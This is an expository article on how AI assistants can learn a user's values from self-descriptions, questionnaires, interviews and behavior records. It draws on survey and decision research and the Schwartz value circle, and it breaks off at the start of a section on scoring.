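# Learning what a user values: self-description, questionnaires, interviews and behavior compared

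## Values, preferences and the four ways to learn them

Value elicitation means finding out what a person treats as important. Psychologists, pollsters, economists and market researchers have done it for decades with surveys and interviews, and companies that run online shops and video feeds do a version of it by tracking what people click. AI assistants are a new use for it. An assistant that answers someone's email or spends their money makes many small decisions for that person, and to make them well it needs to know something about what the person cares about. Designers can get that information from a description the user writes, a questionnaire, an interview, or a record of what the user does.

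Wendy, an invented user, is 52, keeps the books for a roofing company, and wants an assistant to sort her email, give her advice and do her routine buying.

Suppose the designer shows her an empty text box and asks her to describe herself. She writes that her family comes first, she hates waste, she likes to buy from local shops, and she wants short answers. The assistant now has her own words and emphasis, but nothing about money, because she didn't think of it that evening.

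With a questionnaire, Wendy would spend ten minutes rating statements that a psychologist wrote about values such as safety, tradition, excitement and wealth. The assistant could then compare her scores with other people's. Safety would come out very high, excitement near the bottom and the environment in the middle, but the assistant still wouldn't know what safety means to her.

An interviewer could ask her. Wendy explains that her father's shop went bankrupt when she was fifteen, and that to her, being safe means owing nobody anything. When pressed for an exception, she remembers putting $900 of flights on a credit card when her brother was in the hospital, and says she would do it again.

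Her orders and email from the past year are another source of evidence. She mostly bought the cheapest item with free delivery, nearly always from one large online retailer. She answers her brother within minutes but leaves messages from a supplier who disputes an invoice for a week. The record is long and detailed, and nobody had to bother her for it, but it doesn't include her reasons. She may care less about local shops than she thinks, or they may not stock things she needs, such as printer toner.

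### Values, preferences and traits

These accounts differ partly because they describe different kinds of things. A value is a broad goal that a person treats as important across many situations. The usual definition comes from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, whose theory underlies many questionnaires in this field. Yun, Su and Wang (2026), in *AI and My Values*, quote it as "trans-situational goals, varying in importance, that serve as guiding principles". They distinguish values from beliefs, which are what a person holds to be true, and from preferences, which are what a person picks over something else.

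Wendy values financial security. For a trip next month, she prefers a refundable train ticket at $84 to a non-refundable one at $61. The same value leads her to buy the cheapest toner on the market, so one value can make her want to pay more in one case and less in another. Her preferences also depend on her beliefs. If she found out that the railroad always lets passengers change tickets for free, she would take the $61 ticket, but her values would not have changed. The legal scholar Licht, in *Expanded Rationality*, similarly distinguishes values, which are conceptions of the desirable, from whatever a person happens to prefer.

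A personality trait is a lasting tendency in how someone behaves, thinks and feels, whether or not they approve of it. Wendy avoids conflict, so she leaves the supplier's messages unanswered for a week. She doesn't consider avoiding conflict important, and the habit annoys her. An assistant that mistook the delay for a value would start putting off those messages for her, even though she wanted an assistant partly to get them answered. As a rough test, a pattern reflects a value if the person would defend it when someone pointed it out.

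Researchers do not use "values" and "preferences" consistently. *Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI agents that adapt to individual users, groups personality-related traits with tone and reasoning style as "behavioral preferences" and describes this group as often stable across tasks. Its "topical preferences", such as interests and likes and dislikes, vary more with context. *Clarifying Values*, a 2021 review of tools that help patients decide about treatment, uses "values" for whatever matters to someone facing a health decision, from a worldview to a feeling about one feature of a drug. Two studies that both report success at predicting "values" may therefore have predicted quite different things.

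### Whose words, and does anyone ask?

The four inputs differ in who chooses the words and in whether anyone asks the user anything.

| Input | Who chooses the words | Does anyone ask the user? |
|---|---|---|
| Free-text self-description | The user | Yes, with a single open request |
| Questionnaire | The designer, for questions and answers alike | Yes, with the same items for everybody |
| Adaptive interview | The interviewer words the questions, the user words the answers | Yes, and each answer shapes the next question |
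| Behavioral record | The designer, who labels the behavior afterwards | No |

The choice of words matters because people find it hard to describe their values without prompting. *Value-based requirements engineering*, a paper on designing software around what its users care about, treats values as tacit knowledge, which people recognize when they encounter it but struggle to put into words beforehand. If that is right, the empty box is the hardest of the four methods for Wendy. A questionnaire supplies the words, so she only has to recognize which ones describe her. But she can recognize only what somebody put on the list, and "owing nobody anything" is unlikely to be there.

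One advantage of observing behavior instead of asking is that people who don't know a purchase will count as evidence have no reason to tailor it. But somebody still has to decide what the purchase shows about their values. Chat logs are an unusual kind of behavioral evidence because they contain the user's own words, though written for another purpose. Yun and colleagues had 20 people text a chatbot for about a month. A language model then predicted from the logs how each person would answer a 57-item values questionnaire. The predictions matched people's own answers moderately well, but the model tended to overestimate how much they cared about self-direction and underestimate how much they cared about tradition. One possible reason is that people chatting about their day mention the choices they make more than the customs they never question.

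### How a system uses a profile

All four methods produce a profile, the stored account of the user that the assistant works from. The simplest way to use a profile is to put it in the prompt, the text the model receives with each request. For example, the line "Wendy avoids debt and wants short answers" would appear above every request she makes. She can read that line and delete it if it is wrong.

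A year of email is too much to include with every request, so designers also keep material in a memory outside the model. When a request arrives, the system searches the memory and adds only the passages that seem relevant, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. The search should find Wendy's story about the brother in the hospital for a question about flights, but not for one about toner. If it misses the story, the assistant can't use it in its answer.

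Developers can also use the profile in training. They often build a reward model, a separate model that scores possible answers by how well they would suit the user. The assistant can then produce several answers and keep the one with the highest score, or the developers can adjust the assistant itself until it produces high-scoring answers. Training takes far more data than four sentences about family and waste. Xu and colleagues note that explicit statements from users are often highly informative but usually sparse, which is why developers rely on preferences they infer from behavior. Wendy also loses her veto, because she cannot open a trained model and cross out a line.

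Xu and colleagues write the general arrangement as a policy, π(a | s, h, p). It gives the probability that the agent takes action a, given the situation s, the agent's own internal state h (what it has retrieved and worked out so far) and the user's preferences p. Two people can make the same request in the same situation and get different actions because p differs. The outcome then feeds back into p, which lets an assistant improve but can also lock in an early mistake. For example, an assistant that shows Wendy only cheap goods will soon have a record full of cheap purchases.

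### Reliability, validity and retest agreement

Before trusting a profile, a designer will want to know how reliable and valid the measurement behind it was. Reliability is how consistently a measure gives the same result when repeated, and validity is how well it captures what it is meant to capture. Retest agreement is how often people give the same answers when asked again later, and it is the benchmark for any attempt to predict those answers.

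Suppose Wendy answers 20 either-or questions, then answers the same 20 again two weeks later. She gives the same answer to 16 of them, so her retest agreement is 80%. Working from her profile, the assistant correctly predicts 14 of her second answers, or 70%. Her first answers would have predicted only 16 correctly, so the assistant reached 88% of that benchmark, a better result than 70% suggests on its own.

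A good enough predictor could in principle beat the benchmark set by a person's own earlier answers, because those answers contain slips. Suppose Wendy has a leaning on every question but answers against it at random about 11% of the time. Two sets of her answers would then agree about 80% of the time (0.89² + 0.11² ≈ 0.80), while someone who knew all her leanings would predict her answers correctly 89% of the time.

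None of this establishes validity. Wendy might sincerely tell the assistant twice that she would choose the local shop over a cheaper website, and then order from the website both times. Her answers would be reliable but a poor guide to her purchases. They might still be a good guide to how she would like to shop, so a measure's validity depends on what the designer wants to use it for.

Values are also hard to learn because nobody has a correct answer to check against. Partly for that reason, Liang, Glover and Hawkins (2026) tested people twice in *Time after time, the best–worst scaling method is more reliable than ranking*. They had 101 people rank ten life values by importance, then do it again within minutes. Another 100 people twice completed a different task, in which they saw eleven short lists of five or six values and picked the most and least important on each. To score each value,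 the researchers took the number of times a person picked it as most important, subtracted the number of times they picked it as least important, and divided the result by six, the number of times it appeared.

They measured agreement between the two occasions with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for exactly reversed ones. People who ranked the same list twice averaged 0.55. Ten values make 45 pairs, so a tau of 0.55 means that about 35 pairs kept their order and 10 flipped within a few minutes, although psychologists expect real changes in values to take years. The most-and-least task gave more consistent results, at 0.82, but took almost twice as long (8.6 minutes against 4.6 for the two rounds). Some of that agreement may come from memory, since a person who picked "benevolence" five minutes ago can pick it again without much thought.

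Wording made a larger difference than the task did. Some participants saw abstract labels such as "benevolence" on one occasion and examples such as "helpful, honest, forgiving" on the other. Agreement between the two occasions fell to 0.31 for ranking and 0.41 for the most-and-least task. In Schwartz's theory, both wordings name the same value, and everyone had seen a table pairing them at the start.

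### Fischhoff's question

Results like that raise the question of whether people hold settled values that can be uncovered by asking well, or form an answer when asked. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff put this doubt into the title of a 1991 article in *American Psychologist*, "Value Elicitation: Is There Anything in There?"

*The Construction of Preference* (Slovic, 1995) reviews experiments and supports the view that people's values come into being when someone asks for them. The alternatives are that people simply know their values, or that they read them with some error, as they would their body temperature. In one study, on the floor of a Las Vegas casino, 87% of the people who chose the safer of two bets put a higher selling price on the riskier one.

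The evidence that people form their answers on the spot is most convincing when the choice is unfamiliar. Nobody walks into a casino with a settled view on a one-in-six chance of winning 79 chips, but Wendy has had 37 years to think about debt. Fischhoff's later position allows for this difference. In *Constructing Preferences From Labile Values*, Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and Slovic (2006) write that people "cannot know what they want in all possible situations", so they work out specific preferences from more basic values. In a chapter on valuing the environment, Fischhoff (2005) makes this one of four steps a person goes through to answer a question about values. On this account, people already have basic values when they are asked, but often still have to work out their answer.

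Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade (1999), in *Economic Preferences or Attitude Expressions*, propose that what people have are attitudes, meaning feelings for or against things that they consider one at a time. They draw on a study in which visitors to a San Francisco museum judged 37 public issues, such as the threat to the peregrine falcon. Some visitors stated how much they would pay, and others rated the issue's importance, their political support, or the satisfaction they would get from contributing. The four methods ranked the issues similarly, with correlations between 0.76 and 0.87. Each visitor used only one scale, so these correlations compare group averages, and Kahneman and colleagues caution that individual respondents need not show the same agreement. They also point out that separate attitudes to two things do not reliably predict the choice between them, so an assistant may know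 that Wendy likes saving money and likes local shops and still not know where she wants to buy a kettle.

The two answers to Fischhoff's question lead to different choices of method. If values are settled, elicitation procedures can be what *Knowing What You Want* (1988) describes as neutral tools. The designer should pick the most reliable instrument, ask enough questions to average out mistakes in individual answers, and treat any disagreement between a questionnaire and an interview as error in one of them. A short standard questionnaire would be enough for most purposes, and the resulting profile should stay accurate for years.

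If people form their answers when asked, no method of asking is neutral. *Knowing What You Want* describes how a procedure can confuse people who are unsure, hint at a right answer, or make their opinions look firmer and more extreme than they are. Under those conditions, "the method becomes the message". Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic, in *Valuing Environmental Resources*, conclude that the questioner should work as an architect, helping a person build a statement of value they can defend, rather than as an archaeologist hoping to dig up a finished one. That favors an interview, with time to think and a chance to see the trade-offs, over a ten-minute form.

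Payne, Bettman and Schkade (1999), in *Measuring Constructed Preferences*, use the same image and add that the right procedure depends on whether the purpose is prediction or design. Wendy's assistant needs both. To reorder toner, it has to predict what she would have bought, and her past orders are about as close to that situation as evidence can get. If she asks whether to move her father into a care home, the assistant has no earlier choice to look up, and she probably has no finished preference. What she told the interviewer about debt and her brother is relevant, but the assistant would still have to ask her, and how it asks could affect what she decides.

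## Asking users to describe themselves in their own words

A free-text self-description is the easiest of the four inputs to collect. It takes the user a few minutes to write, and a language model can read it without a scoring key. But what people write depends heavily on how the designer asks.

In 2023 OpenAI gave ChatGPT users two text boxes, one for what they wanted it to know about them and one for how they wanted it to respond. In 2025 the company added a menu of preset personalities, such as Cynic and Listener. The menu covers only tone, so users have to write their values in the text boxes. Wendy could have typed her views on debt there, but the question wouldn't have reminded her to.

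Psychologists who study values ask about them by name. In *Values in Words*, Boyd, Wilson and colleagues (2015) asked participants to write for at least six minutes about the "central and most important values that guide your life". They suggested that participants think about the principles people use to make difficult decisions and deal with others, and asked them to explain how each value related to who they were.

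A designer could build on that request as follows:

1. Ask for values by name and suggest six minutes of writing. Don't show examples or categories yet.
2. Tell the user that people usually leave out about half of what matters to them, and ask for as many points again as they have already made.
3. Offer a few category names, such as money, family, health and community, and ask whether anything is missing under each.
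4. Show a checklist of things that other users have written, and let the user tick the ones that apply. Store the ticks separately from what the user wrote unprompted.
5. Have a language model turn the text into concrete rules, and show the user what each rule would do.

These steps help when people forget things that matter to them or when what they write can mean several things, but they don't stop users from describing themselves too favorably.

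### What people leave out

The best evidence on forgetting comes from research on decisions. In *Generating Objectives*, Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008) tested whether people can list their objectives, meaning what they want from an important choice. An objective such as a good location is narrower than a value, but listing objectives is much like Wendy's task of describing herself in an empty text box.

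In Study 1, MBA students imagined that they were choosing a business school again and wrote down every objective relevant to the choice. They then ticked the objectives that mattered to them on a master list of 28, which included "personal growth potential" and "availability of electives", matched the ticked items to their own entries, and ranked the ten most important. The 62 students who completed the task correctly had written 7.4 objectives on average but ticked 13.6, of which 7.6 matched nothing they had written. Among these students, 71% had not written down at least one of their top five objectives, and 10% had not written down the one they ranked first.

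The students left about half of the checklist unticked, so they didn't treat everything on it as relevant. They also had to rank their objectives, which forced them to choose, and on average 4.0 of a student's top ten were ones that he or she hadn't written down. Ticks alone may still exaggerate how much the students missed, since minor objectives are easy to tick. Forgotten objectives made up 56% of the ticks, about 40% of the top ten and 28% of the top five, so these students had remembered the important ones better than the minor ones.

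Alternatively, participants may have overrated the objectives they remembered, because they had just thought of them and wanted to look competent. To reduce that bias, Bond and colleagues repeated the study with executive MBA students, who circled their top ten objectives in class and ranked them by email about a week later, when they were less likely to recall which ones they had come up with themselves. Of the 70 students with usable responses, 35% had left out their most important objective and 79% had left out at least one of their top five. Forgotten objectives made up about 38% of the top ten, close to their share of first places. These were different students, so the delay may not explain all of the increase from 10% to 35%.

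Rankings can't show whether the item in tenth place matters at all, so Study 3 used ratings. The participants were 28 students choosing a summer internship. They had a week to think about their objectives, got a reminder partway through, and could consult anyone they liked. On average, they still missed 7.9 of the 14.8 objectives they later ticked. Several days afterwards, they rated each ticked objective from 1 to 9, along with two items the researchers had planted: mentoring other employees, which no student had mentioned, and improving communication skills, which only five had ticked.

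The objectives that students had written themselves averaged 7.4, and the forgotten ones averaged 6.8. The planted items scored lower, with 4.7 for communication skills and 2.9 for mentoring. If people rated anything plausible as important once they saw it in print, the planted items should have scored much closer to 6.8. The ticks therefore separated objectives that mattered to the students from ones that merely sounded reasonable.

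As Fischhoff's question suggests, a student might read "lets me work with a diverse group of people" and start to care about it on the spot, and the ratings can't rule this out. Bond and colleagues also didn't test whether people with fuller lists make better decisions. On the other hand, they let students decide whether their own entries matched the master list, and some were generous. One student matched having a multicultural group of coworkers to "provides opportunities to interact with senior managers". Stricter matching would have made the students' own lists look even less complete.

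Keeney saw much the same thing at Seagate, the disk drive maker, where he began working in 1995 on the goals of its new software business. He interviewed 12 executives for about an hour each, asked them about customers, shareholders and society, and sent each of them a written list to correct. Together they produced 39 objectives. The average executive had named only 14 of these (36%), and only one had named more than half, even though they were motivated and had plenty of time and an expert prompting them. The executives agreed as a group that the combined list was what the company wanted. That is weaker evidence than if each had ticked the objectives privately, since people may go along with a colleague's goal in a meeting.

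Wendy's description mentions family, waste, local shops and short answers. If she is like these students, she would tick at least four other things on a good list, and some of them would be among the most important to her.

### Getting a fuller answer

Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2010), in *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives*, first asked people why they miss so many of their own objectives. Students listed their objectives for buying a poster, saw a master list, and explained why the two lists differed. Of the 78 usable explanations, 49% were about thinking too narrowly ("got too focused and closed my mind around only a few things") and 36% were about not thinking hard enough.

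The researchers also sorted the objectives from their 2008 data into four categories. In the business-school study, students had written an average of 2.6 objectives from their fullest category and 0.6 from their emptiest. If the category made no difference, the expected numbers would have been 1.8 and 1.4. The gap is weaker evidence of narrow thinking than it looks, because the researchers picked out each student's fullest and emptiest categories after the fact, and purely random forgetting would also leave some categories fuller than others.

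In the largest experiment on remedies for incomplete lists, 295 MBA students listed an average of 6.4 objectives for an internship, then got one of six requests to add more. Five of the requests began with a warning that people typically list fewer than half of their significant objectives at first, and that the missing ones are just as important.

| Request | Students who added anything | Average number added |
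|---|---|---|
| Review your list and add any you missed (no warning) | 20.0% | 0.55 |
| Warning, then add any | 87.7% | 2.77 |
| Warning, then add at least three | 86.5% | 3.08 |
| Warning, then add at least six | 94.0% | 3.90 |
| Warning, then add at least nine | 86.7% | 4.87 |
| Warning, then add any, under four category names | 81.4% | 3.56 |

Without the warning, most students looked at their list and decided it was finished, but nearly all of those who received it added more entries. Setting a higher target produced still more. Students rated the additions about as highly as their original entries, with averages of 7.23 and 7.28 out of 9. Adding category names to the warning made little further difference (3.56 against 2.77), and that difference could be chance.

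Categories did seem to help in a smaller study, where 20 doctoral students listed what they wanted from a dissertation topic. They wrote an average of 7.25 objectives unaided, then added 4.5 more under headings such as "personal objectives after graduating". But every student got the headings, so many of the added objectives may have come just from having a second chance to list them.

A third experiment, with 158 MBA students, tested the effect of giving help at the start. Students who saw category names from the beginning wrote 12.7 objectives on average, against 9.2 for students who started with a blank page. But when both groups saw the master list, they found the same number of missing objectives, 7.9. The categories had apparently led students to split their objectives more finely without covering a wider range of them.

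Giving students examples worked less well. Some students got a page with four objectives already filled in, "to get you started". After Bond and colleagues adjusted for those four, the number of objectives these students wrote did not differ statistically from the blank-page group's, and they later recognized an average of 10.8 objectives they had left out. Memory researchers call this effect part-list cueing, in which seeing some items from a list can make the rest harder to recall. A text box with a gray hint like "I'm a vegetarian and I prefer short answers" may therefore elicit a worse description than an empty one.

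The experiment with category names is also a reason to be careful with the table. A longer list is not necessarily more complete, and even after the successful requests, students recognized many objectives on the master list that they had not listed. The procedure should therefore include the checklist even when the warning has worked, but as the last step, so that it doesn't narrow what people think of for themselves. Bond and colleagues suggest aiming for about twice as many objectives as in the first list.

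Survey researchers have found other ways to get fuller answers to open questions. *Effect of the Question on Survey Responses* (Kalton and Schuman, 1982) reviews experiments in which interviewers told people to think carefully and take their time, commented on how they were doing ("You answered that quickly"), and had them sign a promise to be accurate. In a health study, the combination raised the number of items in open answers by about a fifth. Adding a redundant introduction to a question also led people to report more health problems, possibly because they had longer to think. Remembering a visit to the doctor is easier than naming a value, so these gains may not fully carry over to questions about values. But an assistant can easily comment on answers in the same way. If Wendy quickly sends a nine-word answer, it can point out how fast she replied and ask again.

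### Why not just offer a menu?

If people recognize twice as much as they recall, a designer might be tempted to drop the empty box and just show everybody a list. The best-known test of that idea comes from two survey researchers, Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser, who published a set of experiments in 1979. They asked some people an open question, "What would you most prefer in a job?", and asked others to pick from a card with five options. Kalton and Schuman give the results:

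| What people most prefer in a job | Chose it from the card | Said it unprompted |
|---|---|---|
| High income | 12.4% | Almost the same |
| No danger of being fired | 7.2% | Almost the same |
| Short hours, lots of free time | 3.0% | Somewhat lower |
| Chances for advancement | 17.2% | 1.8% |
| Important work, a feeling of accomplishment | 59.1% | 21.3% |
| Satisfaction, liking the job | Not on the card | 17.0% |
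| Pleasant or enjoyable work | Not on the card | 15.4% |
| Work conditions | Not on the card | 14.9% |

When people answered in their own words, nearly 60% of their answers fell outside the five options on the card. Yet all but 1% of the people who got the card picked one of the five, even though they could have said that none of these was what they wanted most. A designer who only offers a fixed list will therefore see no sign that the most important option is missing.

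That might just mean the card was bad, so Schuman and Presser wrote a better one, using the categories from the open answers, and ran the comparison twice more. The new options still covered only 58% of what people said unprompted, and the two formats still gave different percentages for the options they shared. *other problems with polls*, a page from an online psychology textbook, cites an even wider gap from the same researchers. When they asked what is most important for children to learn to prepare them for life, 61.5% chose "to think for themselves" from a list, but only 4.6% came up with it on their own.

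Someone who doesn't mention advancement in an open answer may still care about it a lot, just as the MBA students failed to mention about half of the objectives they cared about. So if they later choose it from a menu, the menu didn't necessarily put the idea in their head. Open questions also influence the answers people give. Effortmark's *Book review* of Schuman and Presser's book notes that they "are not as open as they seem". For example, a person might take decent pay for granted and mention only what they want beyond it. Someone also has to sort the answers, and "I want to like what I do" could go under satisfaction, pleasant work or accomplishment, depending on who is sorting.

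The question format also changed which groups seemed to differ. With the original card, men were more likely than women to choose pay and advancement, but the open answers showed no such difference. With the improved card, people with more education were less likely to choose security, but the open answers showed no clear pattern. Schuman and Presser gave indirect evidence that a closed question sometimes classifies people more accurately, provided its options come from open answers. It therefore works best to ask an open question first and use the answers to write the options for a closed one.

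Another worry about open questions is that they favor people who are good with words. In *What Do Open-Ended Questions Measure?*, Geer (1988) found that almost everyone answers open questions in American political surveys. The few who didn't seemed uninterested in the particular question rather than unable to answer open questions in general. This is reassuring, but a fluent writer may still give an assistant much more to work with than someone who finds writing a chore.

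In *Do Open-Ended Questions Measure "Salient" Issues?*, Geer (1991) points out that closed questions came to dominate surveys mostly because answers to open questions were harder and more expensive to code, not because open questions measured opinion poorly. Language models have removed much of that expense, so this practical argument for closed questions is now fairly weak.

A menu of options can also grow as people add to it. Salganik's *Wiki surveys* describes a project with the New York City Mayor's Office, which wanted ideas for making the city greener. The office started with 25 ideas. Visitors saw two at a time and picked the better one. They could also add an idea at any point, and it joined the pool once the office approved it. Over about four months, 1,436 people voted and added 464 ideas, and eight of the ten highest-scoring ideas came from the public. An assistant's checklist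 could work the same way. If Wendy writes "owing nobody anything", later users could tick it. To reuse private self-descriptions, the company would need permission and would have to remove anything that identifies the writer.

### From text to scores

An assistant can use Wendy's paragraph as it stands, but a designer who wants to compare users or check the paragraph against a questionnaire needs numbers. Boyd and colleagues tried a very simple way of getting them and argued that it worked better than the standard questionnaire.

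The 767 participants, recruited online, did three tasks in random order. They wrote the six-minute essay about their values, wrote another six-minute essay about everything they had done in the past week, and filled in the Schwartz Value Survey. In that survey, people rate how important 57 items are as guiding principles in their lives, and the ratings yield scores on ten broad values. The researchers used software to group words that tended to occur together, which produced 16 themes in the values essays, such as faith, empathy and work, and 27 in the essays about the week, such as chores, gaming and pet care. A person's score on a theme was the percentage of their words that belonged to it.

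Themes from the values essays correlated with 14 of the 27 behavior themes, while questionnaire scores correlated with only 6. Boyd and colleagues concluded that asking people what is important to them is more informative than a questionnaire with fixed values.

That conclusion is stronger than the evidence. A correlation only had to reach about 0.1 to count, and at that level the value score accounts for 1% of the differences in behavior. The essays also had 16 chances to correlate with each behavior, while the questionnaire had ten. More importantly, the researchers measured behavior by counting words in a second essay by the same person, often written minutes apart from the first, instead of observing what people did. Someone who likes to write about church will probably do so in both essays. A follow-up with the status updates of 130,828 Facebook users has a similar problem because the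 value words and the behavior words came from the same posts, although the researchers removed words that appeared on both lists. The study is decent evidence that essays pick up what people like to write about, but it provides little evidence on whether essays predict what people do.

A safer finding is that the essays and the questionnaire measured different things. Even when a theme in the essays clearly overlapped with a survey value, as honesty does with benevolence, the correlation was small. So a designer can't treat a paragraph of self-description as a quick substitute for a questionnaire.

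Counting words is also a crude way to read a short text. Boyd and colleagues print the full essay of "Participant Z", whose questionnaire scores they found uninformative but whose essay seemed to show strong values. Z scored 4.76% on the work theme, over four times the average of 1.10%. But the essay is only 84 words long, so 4.76% is four words. Two are in the phrase "work hard", and the other two are the word "best", which the researchers also list as typical of the theme. Z uses it in "I try my best to maintain a positive attitude" and "hoping for the best", so half the score comes from phrases that express optimism rather than a work ethic. For the Facebook data, the researchers required at least 200 words per person, which seems a sensible minimum for this method.

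Later tools improved on this. The *Personal Values Dictionary* also counts words, but it is based on Schwartz's theory instead of themes found in a set of essays. Classifiers, which are models trained on texts that people have labeled, can take into account the sentence each word appears in. They have become easy to use. Methods Hub's *Human Value Classification with pyvalues* (2026) is a half-day tutorial that teaches beginning programmers to detect Schwartz's values in text.

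A general language model can estimate a user's values without a word list or labeled examples. The designer gives it the user's text and asks how the user would answer each item in a questionnaire, then averages the answers for each value. To check the estimates, the designer has a sample of users fill in the same questionnaire and compares the results. Yun and colleagues had moderate success with this approach, but they had about a month of chat from each person.

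Wendy's four sentences contain far less. She doesn't mention excitement or tradition, and a model that has to score her on each will probably guess based on what 52-year-old bookkeepers are typically like. The designer would then be storing a stereotype in Wendy's profile as if she had said it. One fix is to let the model answer "no evidence" and require it to quote the words behind every score it does give. The assistant can then use the gaps in the profile to decide what to ask about next. Researchers have used digital twins to test a separate question, how well a short paragraph predicts a person's later answers.

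### Settling what the words mean

Even a complete description can be hard to act on. Wendy says she likes to buy from local shops, which could mean shops within ten miles, shops with an independent owner, or any shop except the large online retailer. Each reading leads to a different order for toner. *Let Me Clarify* (Holter, Sevastjanova and colleagues, 2026) calls a description "soft" to the extent that it allows several valid interpretations.

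One study first checked that people can perceive softness. Participants read phrases about what makes a good school essay, such as "the ideas should be well argued", and wrote down how they would judge each one. Other people rated how soft the phrases were. Phrases rated softer had also drawn a wider range of interpretations (rank correlation 0.73). Individual raters often disagreed, so the pattern holds only for average ratings.

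A language model can estimate softness too. Holter and colleagues had one generate ten readings of a phrase, then measured how much the readings differed. The estimates correlated at 0.74 with the average human ratings. An assistant could use a score like this to decide when to interrupt the user with a question. "Short answers" may be clear enough to act on, while "family comes first" probably isn't.

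A system called AttriFy uses this approach. If a description is very vague, AttriFy asks a question to narrow it down. Once the description is specific enough, AttriFy writes a small program that scores every text in a collection, and shows the user a card with the program's name and what it measures. The user can accept the program, reject it or ask for changes.

In the user study, 32 people defined what they cared about in a collection of student essays, spending 15 minutes with AttriFy and 15 minutes with an ordinary chat system that proposed programs at every step. They rated both systems highly for helping them express what they meant, with no significant differences. When asked which they would use again, 12 chose AttriFy, 16 chose the ordinary chat and 4 had no preference. These choices are weak evidence for either system, because 20 of the 28 people who had a preference picked whichever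 system they had used second.

The participants accepted 88% of AttriFy's proposals and 91% of the other system's. When Holter and colleagues ran the resulting programs on 200 essays, 38% of the programs gave a score of zero to more than half of the essays. A zero isn't always wrong, since some qualities are rare. But most of the programs (63%) only searched for words on a fixed list. A program with a name like "calculate_creativity" can be a simple counting routine, and people seem to approve programs by their names without checking how they work. The researchers did not have independent judges compare the programs with what each person had wanted, so it is unknown how many of the accepted programs failed to match.

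Asking more questions didn't reliably make the answers clearer. From one answer to the next within a topic, estimated softness rose in 46% of cases and fell in 48%. One participant began by asking for strong reasoning, then added empirical evidence, then peer-reviewed sources, then how well the writer tied it all together. Each answer gave more detail about what the person wanted, but the softness estimate rose from 39 to 62 out of 100 because each new requirement was also open to interpretation. Another participant said that a question had made them "carefully search within me" and remember qualities they had left out. A third ended up answering questions about ambiguity in stories, which didn't interest them.

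This suggests that a user's "yes" to a summary of their values is weak evidence that the summary is right. If the assistant shows Wendy the sentence "Wendy supports local businesses", she will almost certainly accept it. Holter and colleagues propose letting people see how their definitions would rank actual items, which gives them something concrete to disagree with. The assistant could tell Wendy that, under this rule, it would have bought last month's toner cartridge from a shop across town, for $14 more and two days later. She may well say no to that, and the assistant would then learn something that wasn't in her paragraph.

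## Giving users a validated questionnaire

Everyone who fills in a questionnaire answers the same questions, so Wendy can't leave out money just because it didn't occur to her that evening. Designers don't have to write their own, because psychologists have spent decades building and testing questionnaires about values. The revised Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ-RR) is a strong current choice, with 57 items, three for each of 19 values. Yun and colleagues had a language model predict people's PVQ-RR answers from their chat logs.

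### Schwartz's circle

The 19 values come from Shalom Schwartz's theory. In *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction*, Schwartz (2021) starts from three requirements for human survival: people have to meet their bodily needs, coordinate with each other, and keep their groups alive. Values are the goals people form to meet these requirements. Since everyone faces these requirements, people in different cultures should recognize the same values, even if they disagree about which matter most.

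Schwartz arranges the values in a circle. Neighboring values are easy to pursue together. A week of surfing, for example, offers both excitement and pleasure. Values on opposite sides tend to conflict, as excitement does with safety. The values blend into one another like the colors on a color wheel, so researchers can divide the circle into as many slices as they need. The original theory had ten values, and the current one has 19, which fall into four broad groups:

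| Broad group | Values, in plain words |
|---|---|
| Self-transcendence | Caring for people close to you, being dependable, justice for everyone, tolerance, protecting nature, humility |
| Conservation | Personal safety, a stable society, obeying rules, not upsetting people, tradition, saving face |
| Self-enhancement | Achievement, wealth, power over people |
| Openness to change | Thinking for yourself, deciding for yourself, excitement, pleasure |

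"Conservation" here means keeping things as they are, not protecting nature. Humility, saving face and pleasure each lie on a border between two groups, so studies sometimes group them differently.

The circle also predicts how values relate to other characteristics. Religiousness, for instance, tends to have its strongest positive link with tradition. The link weakens in both directions around the circle and is weakest or negative for pleasure. A designer can therefore learn something about one value from the scores on its neighbors and opposites.

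### What the user sees

Each item is a sentence about a person and something important to them. One describes somebody who thinks it is important to look after nature. The three achievement items describe people who want to have ambitions, be successful, and have others recognize what they achieve. Wendy would get a version about women and rate how much each woman is like her, from 1 ("not like me at all") to 6 ("very much like me").

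Only the two lowest options mean that the woman described is unlike the respondent, while the other four express increasing likeness. Most people think that values in general are good to have, so they need more options on that side to show differences.

The items never use the word "values", so Wendy only has to recognize someone who resembles her. The instructions ask her to compare the other woman with herself, rather than herself with the other woman. *Measuring the Refined Theory of Individual Values in 49 Cultural Groups* (Schwartz and Cieciuch, 2022) explains that this order keeps Wendy's attention on the other woman's goal, the only thing Wendy knows about her. Otherwise Wendy might think about her own job, age or temperament.

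### How well it has held up

Schwartz and Cieciuch tested the questionnaire on 53,472 people in 49 cultural groups, using 32 language versions. For each new language, a native speaker translated the items and someone else translated them back into English. Schwartz then compared this English version with the original, and the process continued until he was satisfied.

To measure reliability, the researchers used Cronbach's alpha, which is higher the more closely people's answers to the items for one value go together. The average for the 19 values was 0.70. Fifteen of them exceeded 0.60, a lenient threshold that the researchers chose because each value has only three items, in at least 41 of the 49 groups. Schwartz and Cieciuch report weaker results for the other four:

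| Value | Average alpha | Groups above 0.60 |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking for yourself | 0.65 | 35 of 49 |
| Achievement | 0.60 | 27 of 49 |
| Personal safety | 0.58 | 16 of 49 |
| Humility | 0.47 | 4 of 49 |

Wendy values personal safety most, but the questionnaire measures it less reliably than almost any other value. One reason may be that people feel unsafe about different things, such as crime, illness or debt.

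The four broad groups did better, with an average alpha of 0.84, partly because they have more items, which usually raises alpha. Alpha also rises when items repeat each other. Schwartz and Cieciuch noticed that two of the wealth items, about being rich and about the power money brings, were closer in meaning to each other than to the third, about owning things that show off wealth. A high alpha can therefore mean that a scale covers a narrow topic thoroughly.

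When the researchers pooled the 49 groups, all 19 values appeared around the circle in the predicted order. Individual samples gave less clear results: 65% of the 90 that Schwartz examined separated all 19 values. In a later study, *The Theory of Individual Values in the Chinese Population*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested 9,590 people aged 11 to 60 and also found that the questionnaire measured the 19 values consistently.

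Most of the 49 groups were convenience samples, meaning people who were easy for the researchers to recruit. More importantly, these tests show that the items fit together as the theory predicts, which is only one part of validity. They don't show whether the scores predict what people do.

### Scoring the answers

Scoring takes three steps:

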